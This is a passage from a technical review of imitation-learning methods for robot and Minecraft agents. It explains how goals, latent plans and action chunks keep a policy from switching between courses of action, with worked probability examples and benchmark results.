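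Many forms of reinforcement learning can join the two journeys. They estimate the value of being at the taxi stand for someone who wants to reach the museum, then pass this value back to the actions that lead to the taxi stand. Ghugare and colleagues found that methods based only on supervised learning generally can't do this. The researchers restored some of the ability by changing the relabeling step. When a recording passes through a state similar to one in another recording, they sometimes relabel it with a goal reached later in that other recording. This requires a reliable way to tell which states are similar, since two taxi stands may look alike but be in different cities.

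A person can also split a task into steps and prompt the policy with each one in turn, a method called prompt chaining. When Lifshitz and colleagues told STEVE-1 to build a tower, it almost never succeeded because it started without any blocks, and few ten-second windows of gameplay begin with an empty inventory and end with a tower. When they told it to collect dirt for 75 seconds and then build a tower for the next 75, it succeeded in 50 percent of runs. Prompt chaining also raised its success rate at making planks from nearly zero to 70 percent.

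So the model had most of the necessary skills but could not work out their order from the final goal. The schedule also used fixed times, so the agent was told to build after 75 seconds even if it had no dirt, and it kept digging even if it had enough after 20.

### Showing the policy how

An image of a finished house shows what to build but not how. Cai and colleagues therefore give their agent, GROOT, a video of someone doing the task. During training, a network summarizes a clip, and the policy learns to reproduce the clip's actions from that summary. A penalty limits how much information the summary can contain beyond what one could predict from the frames seen so far.

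GROOT and STEVE-1 were both tested on finding diamonds, which mostly lie in a few layers deep underground, so the agent has to dig down to the right depth and then tunnel sideways. GROOT received one video for each stage. It kept to the right depth for a long time and found diamonds in 16 percent of 25 runs. STEVE-1 found none, because it drifted downward soon after the instruction changed and got stuck in the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world.

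Four successes against none could still be chance, but the agents' depths over time support the same conclusion. An outcome-based goal seems badly suited to "keep tunneling at this level", because a short clip of a tunnel looks similar at any depth. The two agents also differ in their training and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the type of goal. STEVE-1 was better at crafting, where the outcome is most of what matters. GROOT was also sensitive to the choice of video, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its learned goals and how people interpret a video.

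*MineDreamer* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison because it keeps STEVE-1's trained policy and changes only the goals the policy receives. The system uses the current screen and the written instruction to generate an image of what the agent should see next. It converts the image into a goal for the policy, then repeats the process after the agent has acted. For "chop a tree", the first image might show the tree a little closer, and a later one might show a missing block of wood.

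With these goals, the policy collected 1.4 times as much wood and 2.1 times as much dirt as with STEVE-1's usual ones. When Zhou and colleagues generated an image only at the start and kept it, the average amount of wood fell from 24.3 to 18.7 and of dirt from 65.2 to 53.5. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, especially for dirt, but a drop is plausible because an image of a distant tree is not much use to an agent already standing beside the trunk. A policy may therefore need its goal input updated as it works, even when the task stays the same.

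Zhou and colleagues also switched instructions in the middle of a run, including on a version of the diamond task where the agent started with a diamond pickaxe and improved vision. When the agent reached the right depth, the instruction changed from digging down to mining sideways. The agent found diamonds in 10 percent of 50 runs, while STEVE-1 found none. An alternative version of the system, which searched a collection of videos for the closest match to the current scene, succeeded in 2 percent of runs. It also did worse than STEVE-1 on some simpler tasks, apparently because the videos never quite fitted the situation.

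Training the image generator also raised a relabeling problem. If every training image showed the moment when someone completed the instruction, the generator would learn to paint the result into any scene. Asked for broken dirt while the agent was looking at the sky, it might put a block of dirt in the sky. The agent would also fail to repeat a task, because the generator's training images would not show what people do after finishing. After chopping the highest log, for example, the agent would keep looking up. Zhou and colleagues therefore included images from before and after each completion. With the combined data, the agent collected 65 blocks of dirt, compared with 39 when each example paired the completed task with a scene from a fixed time earlier.

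### What a fixed goal leaves open

A policy can often reach the same goal in more than one way, such as by passing a parked truck on the left or the right. If half the drivers went each way, π(a | s, g) still has two equal peaks in front of the truck, and a policy that samples at every step can swerve between left and right. For this reason, Play-LMP, a robot policy trained on unscripted play, conditions on a hidden plan as well as the goal. A nearer goal can also remove the ambiguity, since an image of the road just to the left of the truck rules out passing on the right.

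A fixed goal also doesn't show the policy how much of the task it has done, which is why robots without a memory kept reopening the same drawer in the tests by Sobol Mark and colleagues.

Something also has to choose the next goal. In the tests of STEVE-1, GROOT and MineDreamer, researchers wrote the sequence of instructions and decided when to change them. Fournier and colleagues let their agent choose. It tracks how well it can control each object and practices with the ones where its control is changing fastest. This suits an agent that is still learning, but once the agent has become good at laying bricks, this method wouldn't lead it to finish a house.

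Automating the choice of goal can bring goal switching back. Zhou and colleagues' image generator receives the instruction and the current screen but no record of its earlier images. If the agent stands between two equally good trees, the generator may produce an image of the left one and, a moment later, an image of the right one. The agent would then walk back and forth even though the policy followed each goal it was given. Counts of collected wood would show that the agent was slow, but not why. Finding the cause would require saving the sequence of generated images and checking how often the target changed before the agent reached it.

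## Can a hidden plan hold the policy to one course of action?

A latent plan is a learned hidden variable that stands for one course of action. The policy receives it as an extra input that stays the same for a while, so the policy doesn't have to choose again at every step, for example, which side of a truck to pass on. The policy then sticks to one course of action while the plan lasts, provided it uses the plan. In Play-LMP, the robot policy that made the idea popular, a plan lasts about one second, and consistency over longer periods depends on a goal image.

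### One plan for a whole run

Hsiao and colleagues built a simple version for their robot arm with four targets. During training, a second network reads each complete demonstration and assigns it to one of four categories. The policy receives this category along with the current state and learns to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. The categories have no preset meanings, but separating the targets lowers the loss because an action is easier to predict once the target is known.

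A user picks a category, and the policy keeps it until the run ends. The arm reached its target in 98 percent of attempts, compared with 33 percent for the clone without labels and 100 percent for a clone given the true labels.

This design assumes that the same categories are available in every scene. That suits a table with one target in each quadrant, but it suits free play less well, because what a person can sensibly do next depends on what is within reach.

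### The three networks of Play-LMP

In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch, Khansari and colleagues made the plan depend on the current state and a goal. People used virtual reality to control a simulated robot arm and did whatever they liked at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. In one recording, the person picks up the block, pushes the door with it, drops it inside the cabinet and finally drops it off the table.

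Lynch and colleagues assume that a person first chooses an outcome, such as a ball in a cup, and then one of several ways to bring it about, such as placing, tossing or bouncing the ball. Hindsight relabeling supplies the outcome, which is the last state in a short window of the recording. The latent plan is supposed to supply the way. Three networks train together:

- The recognizer receives the whole window and gives a probability distribution over plans that could describe what the person did.
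- The proposer receives only the first state and the goal, and gives a distribution over plans that could connect them.
- The policy receives the current state, the goal and one plan, and gives a distribution over actions.

During training, the plan comes from the recognizer. When the robot is at work, there is no finished recording to read, so the plan comes from the proposer. The loss is

L = L_action + β · KL(recognizer ‖ proposer).

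L_action is the behavior cloning loss with a goal and a plan as inputs, −(1/κ) Σ log π(a_t | s_t, s_g, z), where κ is the number of steps in the window, s_g is the goal and z is the plan. It is lower when the plan makes the person's actions easier to predict. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recognizer's distribution and the proposer's, weighted by β. It trains the proposer to give some probability to every method that people used between similar starts and goals. It also penalizes the recognizer for putting details into the plan that the proposer could not have predicted.

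Without the second term, the recognizer could encode the entire sequence of actions in the plan. L_action would then be very low in training, but the proposer could not produce such plans, so the policy would receive inputs unlike any it had trained on.

### Posterior collapse

If the penalty is too strong, the recognizer outputs the same distribution for every window, and the policy does not use the plan. This is called posterior collapse because the recognizer's distribution is known in statistics as the posterior.

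In the truck example, half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right, and the two sides require different actions at five of the 32 steps in a window. Without a plan, a memoryless policy gives the recorded action a probability of one half at each of those steps, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss each time. Averaged over the window, that is 0.11. A plan that distinguishes left from right removes this loss. But the proposer has no information about which side the driver chose, so it gives each plan a probability of one half, and the divergence is also 0.69. The plan lowers the total loss only if β is below 5/32, or about 0.16. Above that, ignoring the plan gives a lower loss.

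A policy with memory gains even less from the plan. After the first of the five steps, it can infer which side it is on from its own movement, so going without the plan raises the loss only at that first step. The plan then lowers the total loss only if β is below 1/32. This case applies to Play-LMP, whose policy has a memory. More generally, a network that predicts actions well without a plan gains little from using one.

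Lynch and colleagues report that setting β below 1 was enough to avoid collapse. The thresholds in the example don't carry over to their robot, whose actions each consist of eight numbers, all of which the plan can help predict. To check a trained policy for collapse, one can keep the state and goal fixed, swap the plan and see whether the actions change. If they don't, the policy is only a goal-conditioned clone, and in front of the truck it still has the same two equal peaks.

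### What the plan added

Lynch and colleagues tested Play-LMP on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer, pressing a button or rotating the block. They compared it with 18 separate clones, each trained on 100 demonstrations of a single task. They also trained Play-GCBC, which learns from the same play and receives the same goals but has no plan. Lynch and colleagues report these average success rates:

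| Policy | Training data | Exact positions as input | Camera images as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play-LMP | Unlabeled play | 85.5% | 69.4% |
| Play-GCBC | Unlabeled play | 77.9% | 58.7% |
| 18 separate clones | Demonstrations | 70.3% | 66.5% |

Each separate clone learned one task and had no conflicting goals to switch between, so Play-LMP's lead over the clones is not evidence that plans prevent goal switching. Play also covers far more situations, with players reaching about four times as many combinations of object positions as demonstrators in the same amount of time. Even with 30 minutes of play, Play-LMP succeeded 71.8 percent of the time, slightly more than the clones with 90 minutes of demonstrations.

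The comparison with Play-GCBC isolates the plan's effect better. With exact positions as input, the plan added 7.6 percentage points, which is half of Play-LMP's lead over the clones. With camera images it added 10.7 points, but those results have margins of error of 11 to 12 points. Neither comparison measures how often a policy switched methods partway through, so the plan may have helped for some other reason.

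Lynch and colleagues also saw policies trained on play try again after a failure. In one run, Play-LMP needed three attempts to close the sliding door. In another, it knocked over a block and then picked it up. Lynch and colleagues think the policies learned this from the players, who often fumbled and recovered, whereas demonstrations of a task usually don't include such mistakes. This persistence probably comes more from the goal image than from the plan, because the image stays the same across attempts.

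### A commitment of one second

Play-LMP draws a new plan every 32 steps. The robot acts 30 times per second, so each plan lasts roughly one second. The proposer bases each new plan on the current state and the goal, with no record of the previous plan.

If the scene looks the same after a second and two methods are still equally likely, the new plan may use a different method from the old one. Over a five-second approach, the policy would draw five plans, and the chance that all five use the same method is 1 in 16. A policy that sampled independently at every step would make 150 draws in that time. But the arm will usually have moved during the first second, and its new position will make the method it has started more likely. A short plan can therefore be enough to keep the policy to one method if it takes the robot past the point where the methods diverge.

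The hidden plan does not determine the robot's goal. In the tests, a person supplied a goal image, and the policy kept it until the end of the run. Without that image, the plan proposer would lack one of its two inputs. The Minecraft clone in Video PreTraining had no goal, so a series of unconnected one-second plans would have done little to keep it working on a crafting table.

A longer plan would commit the policy for longer, but the proposer would have to guess more of the future from the same two states. The players also did several unrelated things within a few seconds, so a longer window would more often contain a change of goal.

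### Later plan-based policies

The proposer in Play-LMP outputs a single bell curve, which fits two distinct methods poorly. Suppose the plan is a single number, with left plans near −1 and right plans near +1. The best-fitting bell curve is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. About 38 percent of its draws fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the policy has seen few plans or none. Training also moves the plans themselves, which can partly close this gap, but Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve may limit what the plans can represent.

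*What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022) introduced HULC, a policy that uses discrete plans instead of continuous ones. Each plan is a set of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, so the proposer can give half its probability to each of two plans and none to anything in between.

HULC also accepts written goals, following a successor to Play-LMP called MCIL. People described in words what the robot had done in a small number of windows. One network converts goal images and another converts sentences into the same kind of input, so the policy can learn most of its control from unlabeled play, and less than 1 percent of the data needs a description.

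Mees and colleagues found that MCIL mostly learned tasks with fixed objects, such as pushing a button, and often failed with movable blocks. HULC plans from both a fixed camera and a gripper camera, but the policy that carries out the plan uses only the gripper camera and moves relative to the gripper. The plan can then represent "lift the block" wherever the block is.

*DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these policies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot receives five written instructions in a row. A test ends when the robot fails an instruction. The table gives results for policies trained and tested at the same desk.

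| Policy | Plan | Completed the first task | Completed all five | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned clone | None | 64.7% | 1.3% | 1.11 |
| MCIL | Continuous | 76.4% | 9.3% | 1.82 |
| HULC without the gripper-camera policy | Discrete | 78.4% | 20.1% | 2.24 |
| HULC | Discrete | 82.7% | 28.3% | 2.64 |
| DreamFormer | Discrete | 82.3% | 24.3% | 2.52 |

The first two rows come closest to a test of the plan. After completing the first task, the clone without a plan completed the second 44 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for MCIL. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with plans, since a robot can finish one task with its arm in an awkward position for the next.

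HULC differs from MCIL in several ways besides its discrete plans, so its lead over MCIL is not evidence for discrete plans in particular. One difference is that HULC's training images are randomly altered, which makes a network less sensitive to exact appearances. Without these alterations, HULC completed 1.99 tasks on average instead of 2.64, a larger drop than removing its gripper-camera policy caused.

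DreamFormer keeps the recognizer and the proposer but trains the policy differently. It first learns to predict how actions change the scene, then trains the policy in this learned simulation for 32 steps at a time. The policy earns a reward for reaching states similar to those in the recording, even if its actions differ. Because its own mistakes affect the states it reaches during training, it can learn to correct them while pursuing the same plan. When Kotb and colleagues instead trained the policy to copy actions in the simulation, the average fell from 2.44 to 1.70 tasks. They did not test DreamFormer without its plan.

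The comparison also includes GR-1, which learned to predict future images from a large collection of videos before it learned to control the robot. After training at four desks, GR-1 completed 4.21 tasks on average and DreamFormer completed 3.11. So at least on this benchmark, broad visual experience seems to matter more than the details of the plan.

*MimicPlay* (2023) learns plans from videos of people handling objects with their own hands, then uses them to guide a controller trained on a small number of robot demonstrations. It did better than earlier imitation methods on 14 long tasks with a real robot and coped better with disturbances. A hand and a gripper move differently, so a plan useful for both presumably describes the path of the hand or what happens to the objects, and leaves the details of the movement to the controller.

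### Writing the next step in words

A plan can also be a sentence. π0.5, a 2025 robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements for it. Game-TARS's written reasoning can serve the same purpose.

People can read such a plan while the robot is working. The model can also keep its earlier sentences in its input, so its choice of the next subtask can depend on the previous one. Play-LMP's proposer has no record of its earlier plans.

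But a written subtask doesn't guarantee that the policy will stick to one course of action. A model that rewrites the subtask from the current image alone could alternate between two equally good ones, just as the image generator in MineDreamer could alternate between two trees. The policy's movements may also not match the subtask, as with the Minecraft model that didn't act on requests for a wooden pickaxe. And a subtask such as "pass the truck" doesn't specify which side to pass on.

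To test whether written subtasks hold a policy to one course of action, researchers could train the same model on the same recordings with and without them, then count how often each version leaves a subtask unfinished for no visible reason. A higher success rate would not be enough evidence, because learning to name subtasks could improve the model's understanding of the scene even if the written subtasks had no influence on its movements. Replacing the written subtask halfway through a task would test that influence directly.

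### Learning when people change their minds

In Play-LMP, a clock decides when to draw a new plan. IDIL, the method of Seo and Unhelkar, instead learns from the recordings when people change their intentions. It has two parts:

- π(a | s, x) is the probability of action a in state s for someone with intention x.
- ζ(x′ | s, x) is the probability that someone in state s whose last intention was x now has intention x′.

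At each step, the agent draws an intention from ζ and then an action from π. If ζ did not depend on the previous intention, the agent would redraw its intention at every step, like a memoryless clone. If ζ never changed the intention, the agent would keep the same one for the whole run, as in the robot-arm experiment of Hsiao and colleagues. The data determine how close the agent is to either extreme, and this can differ from state to state. A person heading for a landmark usually keeps that intention on the way and changes it on arrival.

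The recordings don't include the intentions, so Seo and Unhelkar alternate between guessing them and improving the model:

1. For each demonstration, find the sequence of intentions that is most probable under the current model.
2. Let the current model perform the task and record what it does.
3. Adjust π so that the model takes the same actions in the same states, with the same intentions, as the demonstrators seem to have done.
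4. Adjust ζ in the same way, treating the choice of an intention as if it were an action.

They repeat this until the model stops improving. They prove that, under certain approximations, each round leaves the model at least as close to the inferred behavior as before. But the process can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones and still may not be the best overall, and a poor first guess about the intentions could lead it there.

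The method first has to distinguish changes of intention from stray movements. Suppose people heading left step left 90 percent of the time, people heading right step right 90 percent of the time, and people change their intention on 1 percent of steps. Someone walks left, takes one step right and continues left. A single stray step is about 1,100 times more probable than two changes of intention, so the method treats the person as heading left throughout. With four steps right in a row, a constant intention is still slightly more probable. With five, two changes of intention are about six times more probable than a constant one.

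Seo and Unhelkar tested IDIL on visiting landmarks and on two tasks of carrying boxes to a truck. The last column gives results when 20 percent of the demonstrations were labeled with the true intentions.

| Task | Experts | Memoryless clone | IQ-Learn | IDIL | IDIL with some labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 landmarks | 15.19 | −8.69 | −2.61 | 16.16 | 16.20 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.32 | −7.08 | 6.06 | 20.64 | 22.25 |
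| 4 landmarks | 29.14 | −10.40 | −8.67 | 13.63 | 24.61 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.09 | −6.25 | −10.92 | 27.88 | 32.84 |
| Boxes, alone | −46.8 | −200.0 | −45.7 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
| Boxes, with a partner | −67.6 | −200.0 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

The scores are averages of three trials, each taken at its best point in training. IQ-Learn is the fairest comparison because it also practices the task during training, while the clone learns only from recordings. IDIL uses IQ-Learn for its third and fourth steps, so the two differ mainly in IDIL's model of intentions. That model made a large difference in the landmark tasks but none in the box tasks, where the state includes the positions of the boxes, which show how much of the work is done.

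A hidden intention does not by itself hold the policy to one course of action. Option-GAIL, an earlier method that also learns hidden variables that change during a run, scored −10.51 with two landmarks. A version of IDIL that learned actions and intentions in a single step scored 1.08. Seo and Unhelkar also plotted each model's paths with three landmarks while holding one intention fixed. IDIL was the only one of the three methods in which each intention led to a different landmark.

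IDIL falls further behind the experts when there are more than three landmarks, probably partly because the model doesn't keep track of which landmarks the agent has visited. Its state includes the agent's position, and its intention is only the landmark the agent is heading for now. With two landmarks this doesn't matter, because the next one is always the other one. With five, an agent that leaves each landmark for a random other one needs 9.3 trips on average to visit them all, while an expert needs five. The agent can therefore carry out every intention it forms and still waste nearly half its trips. Adding a list of visited landmarks to the state would fix this.

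### Errors in the rate of switching

Small errors in ζ can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose people change tasks once a minute on average and the agent acts 20 times per second. The correct probability of a change is then 1 in 1,200, or 0.08 percent per step. If the model estimated it at 0.8 percent, the agent would change tasks about every six seconds. Seo and Unhelkar note that intentions tend to change more slowly than actions and that IDIL does not yet exploit this.

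Even with the correct rate, the timing can be wrong, because ζ has no record of how long the agent has had its current intention. If every person in the data kept to a task for exactly a minute, but nothing in the state shows progress, the agent's intentions will last a minute on average and about 15 percent of them will end within ten seconds. The same problem occurs with the actions within an intention, as in the example of the cook who stirs nine times and then serves.

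Like an ordinary clone, ζ copies changes whose reasons are missing from the recording. But because ζ models switching separately, a designer could lower the probability of a change everywhere, or only in states where people rarely had a good reason for it. An ordinary clone has no single number to adjust, because the tendency to switch goals is spread through the whole network.

IDIL also requires the number of intentions to be set in advance, which is easy with five landmarks but hard with thousands of hours of Minecraft. Inference time grows with the square of that number, so choosing a generously high one would make inference slow.

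### Plans that describe the wrong thing

These losses reward any plan that makes the actions easier to predict, whether or not it reflects the person's purpose. Hsiao and colleagues trained their model on a simulated walker that moved at eight different speeds, and the eight categories came to represent the speeds, as intended. The same training could go wrong on mixed data. If drivers differ in both speed and destination, and speed explains more of their moment-to-moment actions, a plan with only two values would probably separate fast drivers from slow ones. Holding that plan fixed would keep the car at a steady speed, but the car would still switch between destinations.

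The number of categories also matters. When Hsiao and colleagues allowed two categories for three driving speeds, the model grouped similar speeds together. When they allowed more categories than behaviors, it found all the behaviors and split some into variants. Too many categories seem less harmful than too few, at least in these small tasks.

There is some evidence that plans can reflect what people are doing. Lynch and colleagues mapped the plans for 512 random windows of play along with demonstrations of known tasks. Plans for windows with the drawer lay in one region and plans for windows with the buttons in another, although the network had never received task labels. But the arm is also in different places when it handles the drawer and the buttons, so a network that recorded only the arm's position might produce a similar map.

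Cutting recordings at random also makes the person's intention harder to infer. If a window ends just before the gripper closes on a block, the goal image shows the block where it was at the start. The recognizer then has to infer a plan from the movement without any sign of what the person was about to do. Windows that begin and end around contact with an object would give it more evidence of the intention.

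### Plans that outlast their reasons

A plan can also commit the policy to a course of action that no longer makes sense. Suppose an oncoming car appears just after the policy draws a plan to pass a truck on the left. The policy still receives the current image and may brake, but its examples for that plan come mostly from drivers who completed the pass. Play-LMP draws a new plan within a second. IDIL can change its intention at any step because ζ depends on the state, but only if the demonstrations include people who changed theirs in similar situations.

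The recognizer creates a subtler problem because it receives the whole window, including events that the person could not have foreseen. Suppose 10 percent of drivers who start to pass on the left swerve back because a car appears. The recognizer may learn a separate plan for "start left, then swerve back", and the proposer will produce it about 10 percent of the time, even on an empty road. If the policy relies on the plan more than on the image, it will swerve for no reason. The divergence term limits this but doesn't prevent it. *Dichotomy of Control* addresses the same problem with a penalty that removes information about random events from a hidden variable.

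Most of these faults would be easier to find if people could read the plans. A plan in Play-LMP is a list of numbers, and the values in HULC's plans have no names. IDIL's intentions are separate categories, but matching them to the demonstrators' real intentions requires labels. With labels for 20 percent of the demonstrations, IDIL identified the correct intention at 93 percent of steps in the task with three landmarks and 83 percent in the task with five. On the box task with a partner, where real people gave the demonstrations, it was correct at 60 percent of steps, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Its score on that task was still almost the same as the demonstrators', so a policy can perform about as well as people while often misidentifying their intentions.

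## Does committing to several actions at a time stop the dithering?

An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts together and carries out before predicting more. The policy can't switch in the middle of a chunk, so chunks reduce hesitation between two movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. But a chunk usually lasts a second or less, and the policy may switch when it starts the next one.

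### Why joint prediction helps

A single-step policy learns π(a_t | o_t), the probability of one action given the observation at step t, while a chunked policy learns π(a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k−1} | o_t), the joint probability of the next k actions. Each recorded sequence comes from one person, so if half the people went left and half went right, each sequence is all lefts or all rights, and a policy that fits the recordings well does not mix the two within a chunk. The policy has to draw the k actions jointly, because if it drew each one independently, it could still combine a left with a right.

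Suppose a task takes 40 steps, two goals are equally common, and nothing in the state shows which one the agent has started on. The agent keeps to one goal only if every later draw agrees with the first:

| Actions per chunk | Draws in 40 steps | Chance that all draws agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2⁻³⁹, or about 1 in 550 billion |
| 8 | 5 | 1/16 |
| 20 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |

Longer chunks help the policy complete more crossings, but they don't help it choose the right goal. In the corridor where half the demonstrators walk each way, a memoryless clone completes 10 percent of its crossings. It completes 25 percent with chunks of three steps and 50 percent with chunks of nine, which are long enough for the whole crossing. The clone still has to guess the goal, because a person in cell 1 may be setting out for cell 10 or may be one step from finishing at cell 0.

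A chunk also works as a short memory. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bidirectional Decoding* that late in a chunk, the policy is in effect acting on its own earlier actions, but its observation is old. They simulated a demonstrator who walks along a line of states and pauses for five steps in the middle. When every step forward succeeded, a policy that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20 percent of the steps failed at random, executing five actions at a time worked best. At 40 percent, deciding again at every step worked best.

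### The Push-T comparison

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made chunks of this kind a standard part of robot learning. Its policy turns one sample of random noise into a whole sequence of actions, and different samples can lead to different movements from the same observation.

"Diffusion Policy: Visuomotor Policy Learning via Action Diffusion" compares four policies on Push-T, a task in which a robot uses a round tip to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Each policy ran for 40 steps from a position where the tip could go round the block on either side. The paper reports that Diffusion Policy used both sides about equally often and kept to one side in each run. Behavior Transformer, which sorts actions into clusters and picks a cluster at each step, failed to commit to a side. The other two policies favored one side: LSTM-GMM, a network with memory that outputs a mixture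 of bell curves, and implicit behavioral cloning, which scores possible actions and searches for the best.

This comparison illustrates behavior from a single position, with no count of how often each policy changed sides. Chi and colleagues also tested a longer task of pushing two blocks into two squares, with demonstrations that varied the order at random. The transformer version of Diffusion Policy placed both blocks in 94 percent of runs, compared with 71 percent for Behavior Transformer. The convolutional version did so in only 11 percent, although it also predicted chunks. So predicting chunks alone did not guarantee that a policy would finish, and Behavior Transformer did fairly well here despite wavering in Push-T.

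They also found that executing several actions before observing again made movements more consistent and helped the policy get past pauses in the demonstrations, but long sequences made it slow to react. Eight steps worked best for most of their simulated tasks. On their real robot, which received ten commands per second, eight steps would take 0.8 seconds.

### Other reasons why chunks work

Nearly every large robot policy since then has used chunks, but this is weak evidence that chunks stop dithering. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which predicts a single action from an observation several steps old. The delayed policy samples each action separately, so it doesn't commit to a sequence of actions as chunking does.

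On 90 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, an ordinary single-step policy succeeded 69 percent of the time, a chunked policy 89 percent and a delayed policy 94 percent. On Tool Hang, a harder task from another benchmark, the single-step policy succeeded 28 percent of the time, the chunked policy 75 percent and the delayed policy 52 percent. But a policy that chose a new random delay at every step reached 72 percent on Tool Hang, nearly as high as the chunked policy.

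Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign that their policies had learned more than one strategy from the demonstrations. If the policies had learned conflicting strategies, drawing a new action at every step should have ruined their performance. They attribute most of the benefit of chunks to other causes. For example, older observations contain less of the robot's own accumulated error, and a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several different moments, which makes it behave like a group of policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) also found that representing several options does not explain the success of diffusion-like policies on common benchmarks. A simple regression policy that refined its output once did about as well.

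Neither result shows that chunks fail when demonstrators really do conflict, because such conflicts are rare on the usual benchmarks.

### Commitment or a lost option

A policy that has lost one of two options also looks committed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this on Push-T, starting the block half a turn away from its target so that clockwise and counterclockwise pushes were equally good. In the original recordings, 43 percent of the pushes went one way and 57 percent the other, so they balanced the data by pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch.

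Ten diffusion policies, trained identically except for their random starting conditions, each ran 50 times. On average, a policy pushed in its preferred direction in 97.6 percent of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The preferred direction varied from policy to policy, so the task did not favor either direction.

Their explanation concerns how a diffusion policy learns. The network receives a recorded action chunk with random noise added and learns to recover the original. Suppose the chunk is a single number, −1 for clockwise and +1 for counterclockwise, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Given a noisy value x, the guess with the lowest squared error is tanh(x/σ²). If x is 0.5 and the noise is heavy (σ = 3), the guess is 0.06, close to the average of the two directions. With light noise (σ = 0.5), the guess is 0.96.

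Averaging under heavy noise is therefore correct, and an ideal network would separate the two directions as the noise decreases. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the ideal output directly from the recorded chunks. The calculation produced both directions about equally often. The trained networks separated them too weakly. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, moving the input from one direction toward the other changed the network's output only 5.6 percent as much as the ideal output. A slight bias left over from training could then send nearly every run the same way. From the same 256 noise samples, the ideal calculation produced movements close to 174 different recorded chunks, while the trained networks produced movements close to an average of 2.6 chunks.

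To fix this, they changed how noise is paired with chunks during training. Ordinary training pairs them at random. They instead solve a standard matching problem to find the pairing with the smallest total distance between chunks and noise across each batch. Clockwise chunks then tend to receive noise from one region and counterclockwise chunks from another, so the starting noise carries information about the direction.

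In Push-T, the share of runs in the less common direction rose from 2.4 to 35 percent, and the policy covered the target as well as before. On two tasks that a real humanoid robot could do with either arm, the ordinary policy always used the same arm, and the repaired policy used each arm half the time. But success fell from 75 to 60 percent on one task and from 100 to 90 percent on the other. In a simulated task with four options, the option the repair restored succeeded in only 40 percent of attempts.

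A policy can also lose options because it has too little data. In an ordinary recording, a person passes through each exact observation once, so the policy has only one action to copy there and may memorize it. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, 2026) proposes asking the demonstrator for several actions from exactly the same observation. In a synthetic task, policies trained on more actions per observation better matched the variety of the demonstrator's actions. Collecting these extra actions is easy when the demonstrator is a computer program, but with a person, someone would have to reset the scene each time.

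Diffusion policies can keep both the clockwise and counterclockwise directions in Push-T when their training rewards variety. Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2026) trained policies by trial and error with such a reward in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. One of the policies still succeeded in both directions near the point where the better direction changes.

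A branch-point test, like the one with the tree in Minecraft, therefore has to check that a policy still uses both options before it counts changes between them. A policy that uses only one option can't change between them, so the absence of changes isn't evidence that it commits to a choice.

A test needs enough runs to reveal rare choices. If a policy takes an option in 2.4 percent of runs, ten runs have about a 78 percent chance of missing it, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires more than 120 runs. One should also test each trained policy separately. If five policies always push clockwise and five always push counterclockwise, their pooled runs look balanced.

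In Push-T, a policy with only one direction works well until something blocks that side. Restoring the other direction could bring switching back, because each new chunk starts from fresh noise. Zhang and colleagues classified each run by the direction it attempted and did not count changes within a run, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Switching between chunks

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a robot arm that is partway up, following a chunk that passes above an obstacle, when a new chunk arrives that passes below it. Jumping to the new chunk requires a sharp acceleration unlike anything in the training data. Averaging the two chunks makes the movement gentler but steers the arm toward the obstacle. *SEAM* (2026) attributes such jumps to noise drawn independently for each chunk, which can make the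 robot reach for an object from above in one chunk and from the side in the next, even if the scene has hardly changed.

Shorter chunks let a robot react sooner but give it more chances to switch. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with Bidirectional Decoding, which chooses again at every step but takes the previous choice into account:

1. Sample 16 possible chunks.
2. Compare each with the unexecuted part of the chunk chosen one step earlier, giving less weight to actions further in the future.
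3. Compare each with samples from the fully trained policy and from an early, poorly trained version of it.
4. Choose the chunk that best combines closeness to the previous choice with closeness to the good policy and distance from the poor one.
5. Carry out its first action and repeat.

If both sides are equally likely, the chance that none of 16 samples continues on the current side is 1 in 65,536. If the method always picks a matching sample when there is one, a 40-step run has only about a 0.06 percent chance of changing sides. But if only 10 percent of samples pass on the left, all 16 will miss that side 18.5 percent of the time. A run that began on the left would then stay there for about five steps before crossing to the right, and it would almost never cross back. The method would therefore lose the rare option, unless the robot's position soon made it more likely to continue on the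 left.

On seven simulated tasks, Bidirectional Decoding raised success by 32 percent relative to a diffusion policy that sampled one chunk per step and executed its first action. Liu and colleagues also applied it to VQ-BeT, a successor to Behavior Transformer, on Push-T with increasing amounts of random disturbance. The table gives success rates:

| Disturbance | Execute whole chunks | Whole chunks, with the method | Choose at every step | Every step, with the method |
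|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 66.1% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 31.4% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
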